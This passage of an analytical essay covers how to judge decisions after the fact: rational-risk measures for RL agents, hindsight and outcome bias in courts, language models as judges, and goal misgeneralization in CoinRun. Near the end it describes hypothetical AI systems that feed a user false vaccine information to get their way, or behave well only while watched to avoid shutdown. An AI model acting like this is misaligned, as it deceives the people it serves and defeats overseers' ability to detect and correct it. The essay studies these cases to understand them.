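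Qian and colleagues measured the gap in two simple games. In Taxi, the agent collects a passenger and drives to a destination. In Cliff Walking, it crosses a grid without falling off a cliff. Both games are small enough that the researchers could calculate the true values exactly. The environment sometimes replaced the agent's chosen move with a random one during training, but not in deployment. The gap grew as they raised the rate of random moves from 0 to 70 per cent. With the rate at 10 per cent, they also tried methods that discourage overcomplicated solutions. The best setting of one method, which penalizes large internal weights, cut the average gap from 35.3 to 15.1 in Taxi and from 206.7 to 150.1 in Cliff Walking.

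Qian and colleagues regard these results as fully supporting their theory, but the support is limited because they averaged over only five runs and the results varied a good deal between runs. In an appendix, they also report a variant that uses the situations an optimal agent would meet. They say the gap in this variant falls as the environments become more different, although they call this consistent with the main result.

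A small gap also doesn't show that an agent acts well, because an agent that did equally badly in training and deployment would have no gap. In the variant experiment, the gap in Cliff Walking was small early in training, when the agents kept falling off the cliff and their runs ended quickly. In the main experiment, one setting of the weight penalty left the gap in Cliff Walking almost unchanged, at 204.5, but raised the average reward from −96.3 to −41.9. Measuring how much an agent loses in deployment requires the expected rational value risk.

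### Does the measure charge agents with what they could not know?

An agent might learn Cliff Walking in an environment where some of its moves are random. A random move near the edge could send it over, so it has good reason to keep its distance. In deployment there are no random moves, and walking along the edge is safe and quicker. If the agent still keeps one row further away, it takes two more steps than necessary. Qian and colleagues count this as a loss of rationality, although the agent could not have learned from its training that the random moves would stop.

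Qian and colleagues know that others define rationality relative to an agent's information or beliefs, but they give two reasons for using the true values instead. Training is so vast and opaque that examining what an agent is capable of may be intractable, and a measure of behaviour is more directly useful for understanding how agents affect people. These are good reasons for measuring the loss, but not for calling it irrational. A taxi passenger, for example, cares how long the journey takes, whatever the driver could have known. Qian and colleagues write in their introduction that a rational action is optimal "given all information available at that time", yet their definition uses information the agent may not have had.

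Separating out the extrinsic part helps somewhat, because it shows an assessor how much of the gap might come from a change of environment. But the intrinsic part can't all be blamed on the agent either. An agent may do badly in a situation because it drew the wrong lesson from its training, or because it met that situation only once and had little to learn from.

Qian and colleagues also define a practical substitute for cases where nobody can calculate the true values. It uses the values the agent has learned instead, so the agent loses points only when it fails to choose the action it rates highest. They introduce this as an approximation, but it is closer than their main measure to a loss judged by the agent's own estimates. It is too lenient, because an agent that always chose the action it rated highest would get a perfect score however badly it had learned, just as the man in the garage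 does well by the belief-relative standard. Neither measure compares the agent's choice with the best one a good learner could have made after the same training, which would be necessary to judge how well the agent responded to its evidence.

### Overlooked options and different values

All these calculations assume that agent and assessor are choosing from the same list of actions. Suppose the assessor notices an old drainage gate that would have diverted the flood and saved all ten miners. Leaving both shafts open still has a shortfall of one, as it did when the assessor knew where the miners were. But now the rescuers could have saved everyone without knowing where the miners were, if they had thought of the gate. They could not have worked out in advance how much thinking of the gate was worth, because they would already have had to think of it.

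Gilboa's test helps somewhat here because it excludes analysis that would have taken more imagination than one could expect of the agent. The rescuers would probably be embarrassed to have missed the gate if it was marked on a plan in front of them, but not if it was behind a wall that nobody had opened for fifty years. The same problem arises when an assessor describes the situation in a way that never occurred to the agent, as when M had not yet thought of her daughter-in-law as spontaneous.

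Some philosophers have tried to extend the theory to agents who expect to become aware of new possibilities. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) reports that Steele and Stefánsson propose that such an agent's present confidence in a claim should equal the confidence she expects to have after her awareness changes. This resembles the rule used to divide the shortfall, which requires present estimates to equal the average of later ones. The proposal could keep the rescuers from being overconfident if they suspected they had missed something, but it would not direct them to look for a gate.

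The calculations also assume shared values. Suppose an assessor cares only about the chance that every miner survives. For him, leaving both shafts open achieves nothing, while blocking one at random has an even chance of saving everyone. He will think the gambler chose better than the careful rescuers, even if he knows no more than they did. If he put his own values into the formula, he would calculate a loss for the rescuers and none for the gambler. But that loss would not be measured by the rescuers' values, so it would be no evidence that they were irrational. To judge their rationality, he has to use their values and make any criticism of those values separately.

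Qian and colleagues show that if the rewards in training and deployment differ by no more than a fixed amount at each step, the limit on the rational risk gap rises by a term that grows roughly with the square of the length of a run. An assessor can use this result to work out how much a small difference in rewards could matter, but not whether a particular agent did badly because it misjudged the facts or, as may happen with a learned agent, because it was pursuing the wrong goal.

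An agent can also be unsure of her own values. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* is about when she should refine them before acting, just as she might first gather information. If the assessor's values are ones the agent would reach by refining her own, she has some reason to accept his verdict. The rescuers would have no such reason to defer to an assessor who cared only about saving all ten, unless reflection would lead them to stop caring how many died when not everyone could be saved.

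## Do assessors who know the outcome judge fairly?

To judge whether a choice was rational, an assessor has to work out what the odds were when the agent made it. But she often already knows the outcome, as investigators of the mine flood know which shaft the miners were in. Psychologists have tested whether people can set such knowledge aside, and in most experiments people could not do so completely.

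### Hindsight bias

*Hindsight bias* is the tendency to think an event was more predictable than it was, after learning that it happened. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the first experiments on it in 1975. In one, students read about a conflict between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814 and estimated how likely each of four endings had been: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, or a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. Fischhoff told one group nothing about the ending, and told each of the other four groups that a different ending had happened. On average, students who were told no ending gave a British victory a probability of about 34 per cent, while those who were told the British had won gave it about 57 per cent.

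In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they had not heard the ending, but they still found that ending more likely. According to *I knew it all along*, this happened even in a later study where he warned people about the bias and told them to avoid it. Fischhoff thought that people absorb an outcome into the rest of what they know as soon as they hear it. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), he writes that the bias arises when people don't realize how much observing an event has changed their view of the world. Someone who learns that the miners were in shaft A may remember a noise from that direction and think the rescuers should have paid attention to it, though at the time it was one noise among many.

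Attempts to repeat the second experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists a success by Chen and colleagues (2021), with 890 participants. Knowing an outcome raised its judged probability by an average of 0.60 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual answers vary). Chen and colleagues also repeated a 1977 experiment about predictions of future results, with 608 people, and found an effect of 0.40. But in *Hindsight Bias*, Seda and colleagues (2025) ran a preregistered replication (one planned before data collection) with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference. When they pooled all their comparisons afterwards, the effect was 0.12. FORRT lists another failure, from 2024, but its description is so similar to the Brazilian study that it may concern the same participants.

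The psychologist Mark Rubin quotes a 2026 paper by Blank and colleagues, who looked for hindsight bias in researchers' judgements of their own results. Rubin reports that they concluded psychologists had overestimated how general the bias is. That seems a reasonable reading of the replications too. The bias probably exists, but an assessor can't assume that it distorts every judgement made after the event, or assume how large the distortion is.

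### A flood in front of a jury

Hindsight bias matters most when someone is held responsible for a decision. In an American negligence case, a court must judge the defendant by what he knew before the injury. Many courts use Judge Learned Hand's formula, under which a defendant should have taken a precaution if its cost was less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the harm. A jury that overestimates the probability will therefore think a sensible defendant was careless.

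Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested this with 76 Stanford undergraduates. The students watched slides and listened to a half-hour recording about the city of Duluth, which had to decide whether to pay an operator to watch a drawbridge it had built in winter, when ice or debris could collect under the bridge and cause a flood. An operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would do $1,000,000 of damage, so hiring one made sense only if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10 per cent. Six witnesses discussed the risk. The river had reached dangerous levels in five of the past sixty years, though never as high as the bridge, and two dock inspectors disagreed about how often boats broke loose.

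Some students heard this as a planning hearing before the decision. The others heard the same evidence as a trial, after the city had decided against an operator and a barge had lodged under the bridge and flooded a bakery. The judge told these jurors to use the information available when the city made its decision. In one version he also warned them about hindsight and asked them to think about how else things could have gone.

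| What the students heard | Number of students | Thought the city should hire, or should have hired, the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Planning hearing before any flood | 25 | 24% |
| Trial after the flood | 26 | 58% |
| Trial after the flood, with warning | 25 | 56% |

Most jurors condemned a decision that three quarters of the planners would have made, and the warning made no significant difference. Estimates of the risk shifted less than the verdicts did. Kamin and Rachlinski's figures imply an average estimate of about 9 per cent at the hearing and 13 per cent at the trial. These averages fall on either side of the 10 per cent threshold, so a modest change in estimated probability could reverse the majority's verdict.

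Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that some jurors may have reached a verdict first and then chosen an estimate to suit it. Planners and jurors who reached the same verdict gave similar estimates. The students also worked alone, whereas real jurors deliberate, and a real trial may lead people to look for someone to blame. The difference between the groups also doesn't prove that the planners were right about the river, since people may underestimate dangers that haven't happened yet. But the city could only have used an estimate made without knowing the outcome, as the planners' was, and the jurors were supposed to judge the city by that standard.

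### Outcome bias

An assessor might estimate the odds correctly and still think worse of a decision because it turned out badly, which is called *outcome bias*. *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* explains how this can combine with hindsight bias in court. An accident looks more predictable than it was, and people assume that whoever caused it was careless.

Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated outcome bias in 1988 in five studies of undergraduates, the first with only 20 participants. They described decisions about medical treatment or money, gave the results, and asked how good the thinking behind each decision was. In the best-known case, a 55-year-old man has had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but some patients die from it. His physician decides to operate. The operation succeeds in one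 version of the case, and the man dies in the other.

*Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of answers from more than 2,000 people, includes this case. People rated the decision on a scale from −3 (very bad) to 3 (excellent). The average was 1.66 when the operation succeeded and 0.88 when the patient died. If equal numbers of people read each version, the difference is about 0.6 standard deviations. The difference was somewhat smaller in a later round, when the averages were 1.64 and 1.04. The decision that people rated lower had the better odds, because the stated risk of death was 2 per cent in the version in which the patient died and 8 per cent in the version in which he lived.

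*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) is a preregistered replication of the first study with 692 people. Baron and Hershey's participants had each seen both good and bad outcomes, which might have encouraged them to compare the two, so the replication showed each person only one kind. It found the same bias. The evidence for outcome bias is therefore more consistent than the evidence for hindsight bias, though fewer people have tried to replicate outcome bias.

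Experienced assessors show outcome bias too. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, researchers in the Netherlands asked 62 supervisors of trainee family doctors to give each of six diagnostic decisions a mark out of ten. Each case had two versions that differed only in the last sentence, which gave the patient's outcome. The average mark was 6.26 after a good outcome and 5.25 after a bad one. A mark of 5 or below meant insufficient performance, so a difference of one mark could decide whether a trainee passed.

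### When a bad outcome is evidence of a bad decision

These assessors have a defence, because bad decisions lead to bad outcomes more often than good decisions do. If an assessor does not know what the agent knew, a bad outcome is some evidence that the decision was bad, and she would be wrong to ignore it.

How much weight the outcome deserves depends on how much more often it follows bad decisions. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 decisions to operate are careless, and that 12 per cent of patients die after a careless decision and 4 per cent after a careful one. Of the 1,000 patients, 12 will die after careless decisions and 36 after careful ones. A death therefore raises the probability that the surgeon was careless from 10 per cent to 12 in 48, or 25 per cent. A survival lowers it only to about 9 per cent. In general, the assessor takes the odds that the decision was careless and multiplies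 them by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the outcome is after a careless decision than after a careful one:

odds after the outcome = odds before the outcome × likelihood ratio

Here the ratio is three, so odds of 1 to 9 become odds of 1 to 3. The death justifies more suspicion, but three quarters of the surgeons whose patients died had decided carefully. In a civil case, where the claimant usually has to show that negligence is more likely than not, the death alone would not be enough. A series of deaths would be stronger evidence. If a surgeon always decides in the same way and both patients die in two operations, the probability that she is careless rises to 50 per cent.

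Once the assessor learns everything the surgeon knew, she can check directly whether that information supported operating, and the death adds no further evidence. A good outcome doesn't always count in the agent's favour either. If all ten miners survive although the odds were even, a rescuer must have gambled on a shaft. An assessor who assumes that good results come from good decisions would still praise him, and so would one who counts errors.

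This defence may explain part of what happened in the Duluth experiment. The two most popular estimates of the risk were 5 and 15 per cent. Suppose a juror thinks each equally likely to be right, so that her own estimate is 10 per cent. A flood in the bridge's first winter is three times as probable if the risk is 15 per cent as it is if the risk is 5 per cent. After learning of the flood, she should therefore be 75 per cent confident in the higher figure, and her estimate should rise to 12.5 per cent. That is a large part of the rise that Kamin and Rachlinski found, and her reasoning about the river is correct. But the judge asked her what the city's information supported before the flood, and the answer is still 10 per cent. If she holds the city liable because of her new estimate, she is judging it by a fact that was not part of its evidence.

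Researchers can weaken the defence by giving participants everything the agent had to go on. Baron and Hershey's participants understood that they had all the relevant information available to the person deciding. Even so, someone might suspect that a physician whose patient died had overlooked something about the patient. That suspicion is harder to justify for bets with stated odds, which Baron and Hershey also used. Their students thought better of a choice when the rejected option turned out badly. Since the odds were known, that outcome was no evidence of how well the chooser had thought. The students who were asked whether outcomes should affect such ratings said no.

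So the bias is real, although the difference between verdicts before and after an event doesn't measure it exactly. Courts also have to separate legitimate evidence from bias. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, finds that courts have no systematic way to decide when an outcome is relevant to the quality of a decision, and that those in several areas of law have reached conflicting answers.

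### How courts fix the standpoint

The best-known legal rule against hindsight comes from *Graham v. Connor*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1989. Dethorne Graham, a diabetic, felt an insulin reaction coming on and hurried into a shop to buy orange juice, but he saw a long queue and hurried out. Connor, a police officer, thought this was suspicious and stopped the car Graham was in. Other officers arrived and handcuffed Graham, who suffered a broken foot and other injuries before Connor learned that nothing had happened at the shop.

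The Court held that judges must assess police force from the standpoint of a "reasonable officer on the scene, rather than with the 20/20 vision of hindsight". It added that an officer's intentions, good or bad, do not affect whether the force is lawful. This is close to an evidence-relative standard. Neither Graham's innocence nor the officers' sincerity settles whether the force was reasonable. Lord's account of rationality requires someone to act for the right reasons, whereas an officer who uses reasonable force out of spite passes the Court's test. The Court did not decide whether the force used on Graham was reasonable, and sent the case back to the lower courts.

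A court that judges an officer's actions from the officer's standpoint must still decide how far back to look. In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), Roberto Felix, an officer near Houston, had stopped Ashtian Barnes over unpaid tolls linked to his car. When Barnes began to drive away, Felix jumped onto the doorsill of the moving car and fired two shots, killing him. The lower courts considered only the two seconds or so before the shooting, when Felix was clinging to the car and could reasonably fear for his life. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this approach and held that judges must consider all the circumstances, including earlier events that affect how a reasonable officer would have understood the later ones.

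Looking further back in this way is not hindsight, because Felix knew why he had stopped the car and what had happened since. The Court did not decide whether an officer's part in creating the danger counts against him. That question resembles the one about rescuers who could have telephoned the miners but didn't. An assessor who considers only the rescuers' final choice will overlook an earlier one that may have been worse.

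Courts also differ over which mistakes excuse. An *honest* mistake is one the agent sincerely made, while a *reasonable* mistake is one a sensible person could have made on the same evidence. The man who drinks petrol in the garage makes an honest mistake and the man in the bar makes a reasonable one. English law uses both tests. In 1998, an officer on a night raid in Sussex shot dead James Ashley, who was naked and unarmed. The officer said he had thought Ashley was about to attack, and a criminal court acquitted him. In English criminal law, someone who pleads self-defence may rely on an honest belief even if it was unreasonable, although the force must be reasonable given that belief. But when Ashley's family sued the police, the House of Lords held in 2008 that a mistaken belief must be reasonable as well as honest to be a defence in a civil claim. The difference is defensible, since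 the criminal court was deciding whether to punish the officer, while the civil case was about whether the family had a claim for the harm.

None of these rules ensures that a judge or juror can take the standpoint the law prescribes. Kamin and Rachlinski describe an experiment by Casper, Benedict and Perry (1989) in which students and adults called for jury service assessed a claim about an illegal police search. They were more sympathetic to the person suing when the police had found nothing, although the legality of a search doesn't depend on what the police find. Professional training doesn't seem to remove the problem. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judicial decisions, lists hindsight bias among the biases experimenters have found in jurors and professional judges.

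Asking people to consider other outcomes has reduced the bias in some experiments, but participants in those experiments had to give reasons why things might have gone differently. Kamin and Rachlinski suggest that a verdict form could require jurors to write down other possible outcomes. Other scholars have proposed splitting a trial so that jurors judge the defendant's conduct before they hear the outcome. This would address the cause of the bias, but jurors in a negligence trial can usually guess that an accident happened.

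### Language models as judges

Researchers increasingly use language models to judge people's decisions and the work of other AI systems. These models learned from human writing, so they might share human biases. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, looked for hindsight bias using 90 short descriptions of everyday situations, each with two possible results. A model first estimated how likely each result was. In a separate conversation, Jhang told it that one of them had happened and asked it to ignore this and predict from the situation alone.

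GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash gave slightly lower figures on average after learning the result, whereas hindsight bias would have raised them. After statistical correction, the drop was at least 0.3 percentage points in the setting with the weakest result and at least 2.4 in the one with the strongest. When Jhang left out the instruction to set the result aside, Sonnet's answers were 3.9 points higher than with it. The instruction may have made the models overcorrect, but Jhang does not identify a cause. The models may also have seen these situations in training, since they are publicly available. When Jhang asked for five weighted estimates instead of one, the shift after learning the result rose by about 4.5 points in one setting of Gemini.

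This result shows no sign of the usual human bias, but estimating the chances of everyday events is quite different from judging a surgeon. For medicine, Jhang cites contrary evidence from Matsuura and colleagues (2026), who found that knowing the outcome shifted models' judgements of clinical timelines in a way that fits hindsight bias.

A language model acting as judge may also have learned the outcome in training, even if nobody tells it. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) points out that training texts often include both the original news of an event and later articles about what followed. A model that seems to predict how a share price reacted to an announcement may instead be reproducing what those later articles reported. Hiding the outcome from such a judge therefore may not put it in the agent's position, unless the case is more recent than the model's training data.

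The case file can also reveal the outcome. Some tests of medical AI systems use patient histories from discharge summaries, which doctors write after they know the diagnosis. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks* (2026) compared these histories with texts based on what was on record when the patient arrived. Language models found the diagnosis much more easily from the later texts. This difference is an upper limit on the effect of hindsight. But a human or machine judge who read only the later text could easily think a doctor had missed something obvious.

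No one seems to have published a controlled test of outcome bias in language models used as judges, in which the same decision leads to a good result in one version and a bad result in another. The surgery case would be easy to use for this, and the answer matters because developers often train AI systems on verdicts about how their actions turned out. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) reports an "outcome bias" in a language-model judge, but there the term means giving too much weight to what agents did and too little to why they did it, rather than being swayed by luck. The judge assessed AI agents playing a game in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or refuses. Human readers marked agents down for giving incoherent reasons for their proposals, but the language model often overlooked the incoherence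 as long as the rules allowed the proposal, so it could not have told a rational choice from one that merely looked acceptable.

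## Is a learned agent that pursues a proxy mistaken about the facts or about the goal?

An overseer may know exactly what she wanted a trained program to do and how far it fell short, but still not know why. The maze program that runs to the green cupboard is one example. Researchers have produced such cases on purpose, and the best known uses a video game.

### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a program to play the game on 100,000 computer-generated levels. The program earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level, the coin lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The researchers then moved the coin to random places the character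 could reach. The program still got past the monsters and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*, in which a trained system keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a proxy objective. They distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the character dies or gets stuck. Goal misgeneralization may be more dangerous, because a skilled system can bring about bad results that an incompetent one could not.

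They also trained programs with the coin placed at random in some of the levels. Doing this in just 2 per cent of the levels made the programs much more likely to go for the coin in the test, and larger shares helped further. Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training method in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). They trained their program on levels where the coin could be anywhere in the last fifth, and it learned to find the coin anywhere in a level.

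A program that ignores the coin will still run into it occasionally. To find out how often, both teams made the coin invisible. Langosco and colleagues' original program missed visible coins somewhat less often than invisible ones, and Shah and colleagues' program scored almost the same whether or not it could see the coin. So the coin had at most a small influence on where either program went.

Shah and colleagues also describe a case that nobody designed to go wrong. An agent in a three-dimensional world earned rewards for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, which changed from one episode to the next. During training, a partner sometimes visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it and to remember the order after it had gone. The researchers then substituted a partner that always visited them in a wrong order. The agent followed this partner too and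 did far worse than an agent moving at random, although it could observe each penalty as it came.

### Two explanations of the same run

One could describe the CoinRun program either as a *mistaken coin-seeker*, which wants the coin and believes it is at the end of the level, or as an *end-seeker*, which wants to reach the end and is indifferent to coins.

| Situation | Mistaken coin-seeker | End-seeker |
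|---|---|---|
| The coin is at the end | Runs to the end | Runs to the end |
| The coin is elsewhere and the agent has not registered this | Runs to the end | Runs to the end |
| The coin is elsewhere and the agent has registered this | Goes to the coin | Runs to the end |

Every training level was of the kind in the top row, so both agents would have earned the same score, which gave the training process no basis for preferring either. Moving the coin isn't enough to tell them apart, because a coin-seeker that doesn't detect the move will also run past it.

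It matters which description is right. The mistaken coin-seeker is roughly like the man in the bar. The coin had been at the end 100,000 times, so the agent's experience supported its belief, and the overseer could correct it by giving it better information. The end-seeker need not be wrong about anything in the level. It does well by its own goal, and telling it where the coin is would not change its behavior.

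In the same run, the program might instead have been heading for the end wall or simply moving right. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues let the character pass through the wall. It reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right.

Researchers trained a program to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. They reported that it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Its training had not settled whether colour or shape mattered. If the designers wanted lines, this was goal misgeneralization, but if they wanted yellow things, the program did what they intended.

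### Why behaviour alone cannot decide

Even when we assume that an agent is rational and well informed, its choices may fit more than one goal. In an example from Shah and colleagues, Alice's software assistant has to learn her taste in flights from those she has booked. She loses 1 point for each unit of cost, 5 for a stop and 3 for flying at night. The assistant concludes that she gains 1 point for each unit of cost, loses 5 for a stop and gains 2 for flying at night. Both sets of weights put the flight she booked first:

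| Flight | Score by Alice's weights | Score by the assistant's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Cost 7, non-stop, at night (booked) | −10 | 9 |
| Cost 4, one stop, at night | −12 | 1 |
| Cost 8, one stop, by day | −13 | 3 |

The assistant has inferred that Alice likes expensive night flights, and it may later book her the worst flight on offer. More bookings would reveal the error, because she would eventually choose between a cheap and an expensive non-stop flight.

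More observation does not help if the agent may also be irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an agent into two parts. A *reward function* represents what the agent wants by giving a number to each action in each situation. A *planner* turns any reward function into a *policy*, which is a list of what the agent would do in every situation. The planner contains all the agent's biases and false beliefs. They then suppose that an observer knows the whole policy and tries to infer which planner and reward function produced it.

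They prove that any reward function at all could have produced it, given a suitable planner. Three of the possible pairs are especially simple to construct:

| | Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Rational agent | Chooses the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the agent in fact does, 0 for anything else |
| Anti-rational agent | Chooses the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the agent in fact does, 0 for anything else |
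| Agent with no goal | Produces the same policy whatever the rewards are | 0 for everything |

In CoinRun, the program may be rational and have the goal of doing exactly what it does, or it may have the opposite goal and fail at every step, or it may have no goal. In all three cases, it would make the same moves in every possible level.

Choosing the simplest description does not rule out these contrived ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. By this measure, the three pairs are about as simple as any that fit the policy, because a few lines of code can turn the policy into each of them. Reversing both the planner and the reward function also barely changes the length, so a plausible account of someone's desires is about as simple as one in which she wants the opposite and always fails to get it. Armstrong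 and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that a plausible account has to be longer than the contrived ones because it must record how strong each of a person's biases is.

Being wrong about the reward function can lead to large losses. An assistant that knows nothing about which reward function is the real one cannot protect itself by acting cautiously. Whatever it does, its loss under some reward function will be at least half the maximum possible.

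An overseer must therefore assume something about how agents go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative*, because they concern what counts as roughly rational behaviour and cannot come from observation alone. People routinely make them about each other, and often agree. The table that separated the coin-seeker from the end-seeker also depends on the assumption that an agent that wants a coin and registers where it is will go there. This seems safe to assume, but without it an overseer can explain any behaviour with any goal.

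Armstrong and Mindermann's result concerns an observer who has only the policy. An overseer of a trained program also knows how the designers scored it and may be able to examine its internal workings. But to find a goal in those workings, she would still have to assume some view about what makes an internal state a goal.

### Inferring beliefs and goals together

With suitable assumptions, an observer can estimate an agent's beliefs and goals at the same time. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, extend a method that Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum developed, known as *Bayesian inverse planning*. It starts from a model of how agents with various beliefs and goals would act, and then works backwards from what an agent did:

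probability of beliefs and goals given the actions ∝ probability of the actions given those beliefs and goals × prior probability of those beliefs and goals

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". In this model, agents usually choose what seems best to them but sometimes make mistakes. The higher an action's expected value under the agent's own beliefs, the more likely the agent is to take it.

In one of their cases, Beth takes a long route to a vegetarian café, perhaps to avoid a doughnut shop that would tempt her. But if a noodle shop is closed and she might not know it, she may have set out for noodles. Her route is some evidence that she likes noodles if she very probably thought the noodle shop was open, but no evidence either way if she knew it was closed.

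An observer who ignores such possibilities can get someone's preferences backwards. Evans and colleagues describe an agent who eats at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once. A model that allows for temptation gives a 0.59 probability that the agent prefers the café, while one that doesn't allow for it infers a preference for doughnuts. The researchers also asked 120 people to explain routes like Beth's, telling them that the agent knew all about the restaurants. They rated explanations that mentioned temptation highest, so people seem to make assumptions similar to the first model's.

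To apply the method to CoinRun, suppose an overseer thinks the program's goal is equally likely to be the coin or the end of the level. She gives a 20 per cent chance that it believes the coin is at the end regardless of what is on the screen, and an 80 per cent chance that it knows where the coin is. She also assumes that 95 per cent of the time it does what its goal and belief favour. The coin is in the middle of the level, and the program runs past it.

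| Goal and belief | Probability before | Chance of running past | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the coin, knows where it is | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.020 | 3.4% |
| Wants the coin, thinks it is at the end | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.095 | 16.1% |
| Wants the end, knows where the coin is | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.380 | 64.4% |
| Wants the end, thinks the coin is at the end | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.095 | 16.1% |

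The products add up to 0.59, and dividing each by this total gives the last column. The probability that the program wants the end has risen from 50 to about 81 per cent. In a training level, with the coin at the end, all four rows would have had a chance of 0.95, so even 100,000 such runs would have left the probabilities unchanged.

The answer also depends on how likely the overseer thought a false belief was. If she had put the chance at 80 per cent instead of 20, the probability that the program wants the end would have risen only to 55 per cent after the same run. An overseer who assumes that the program sees what she sees will conclude too quickly that it has the wrong goal.

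Judging an agent that is still learning requires further assumptions, because its early mistakes may reflect inexperience. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an observer who tries to infer what such an agent is learning to pursue. They model the learner either as an agent that has no regret in the long run or as one whose choices approach a noisy version of the best policy. In each case, they prove guarantees for some inference methods or show that no guarantee is possible.

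### The information test

Besides watching the agent, the overseer can run an *information test*, in which she gives it the fact it lacked and sees whether its choice changes. A mistaken coin-seeker that learns where the coin is will go there, while an end-seeker will keep running to the end.

The fact must matter to the intended objective but not to the proxy. Telling the CoinRun program that a pit blocks the way to the end would not help, because both an end-seeker and a coin-seeker that thinks the coin is at the end would have reason to change course. For the maze program, a suitable fact would be that the green door belongs to a cupboard.

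Shah and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which an agent clearly fails the test. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, Alice trains an AI system to arrange her social life, and it books restaurants. When the pandemic begins, she asks for a video call. The system knows she would prefer one, but it tries to persuade her to go to a restaurant by giving her false information about vaccines. Since the system already knows what she wants, more information about her wishes won't correct it.

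Real agents are harder to judge because they may not take in the information. The coin in CoinRun was visible, but the program had never needed to distinguish a level with a coin in the middle from one without, so it may not have picked out the coin at all. The coin's visibility is therefore not enough to show that the program failed the test. The program also had no memory and chose each move from the current picture alone, so an overseer could not have told it where the coin was before the run and expected it to remember.

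The table below continues the calculation. The program has run past the coin once, the overseer tries to inform it, and it runs past the coin again.

| Chance given beforehand to a false belief | Wants the end, after the first run | After the second run, if the information certainly got through | After the second run, if it had an even chance of getting through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 81% | 99% | 90% |
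| 80% | 55% | 96% | 70% |

Before relying on the test, an overseer should check that the agent can use the information for something else. For example, if the program can jump over a coin when rewarded for it, it can presumably tell where coins are.

An agent may also hear information without believing it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a football referee who thinks his linesmen took bribes. He wants to make the right call, but he discounts their correct report that a player was onside and rules the player offside. The agent that followed the bad partner may be similar. Its penalties were evidence that the partner was wrong, and Shah and colleagues think it could in principle have worked this out. But the partner had never been wrong during training, so the agent may not have learned to treat penalties as a reason to distrust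 the partner. Its persistence is evidence, but not proof, that following was its goal.

An agent can also pass the test while pursuing the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues consider such an agent, which knows its designers may shut it down if it behaves badly and so behaves well while it thinks they are watching. It would go to the coin as soon as an overseer pointed it out, but run to the end when it thought nobody was checking. Suppose the overseer's information certainly reaches the program in the calculation, and the program then goes to the coin. The probability that it wants the coin rises to 82 per cent if no end-seeker would pretend, but only to 32 per cent if half of all end-seekers would suspect a test and go to the coin for that reason.

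Finally, the overseer must inform the agent without changing its goal. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a program trained with a "concept extrapolation" algorithm went for the coin after further training on levels where the coin had been moved, even though it received no reward information on those levels. This is a useful result for training, but it doesn't show that the coin had been the program's goal all along. An agent that updates its parameters as it receives new information may also change its goal.

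### Defining goal misgeneralization

One might expect formal definitions of goal misgeneralization to settle whether the agent is mistaken about the facts or about the goal. Langosco and colleagues compare how probable an agent's path is if it was pursuing some goal and if it was a *device*, which reacts in a fixed way to whatever is in front of it. They say an agent misgeneralizes if it earns little reward in the new situation and its path is more probable if it was pursuing a goal. In a small grid, a path leading straight to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of coming from a goal-pursuing agent rather than a device. The probability was only 0.07 for a path that wandered until it happened on a memorized route.

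Shah and colleagues drop the comparison with devices and add that the system must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation, meaning that a little further training would get it to do so. Its behaviour must fit some other goal and not the intended one. They state that the system need not contain any representation of a goal or have a "desire" to pursue it.

Friedl and colleagues give a more mathematical definition. Let *U* be the objective used in training and *S* the set of situations that training covered. An agent misgeneralizes in a new set of situations if:

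- it acts optimally for *U* throughout *S*; and
- in the new situations it acts optimally for some other objective *Ũ*, but very badly by *U*.

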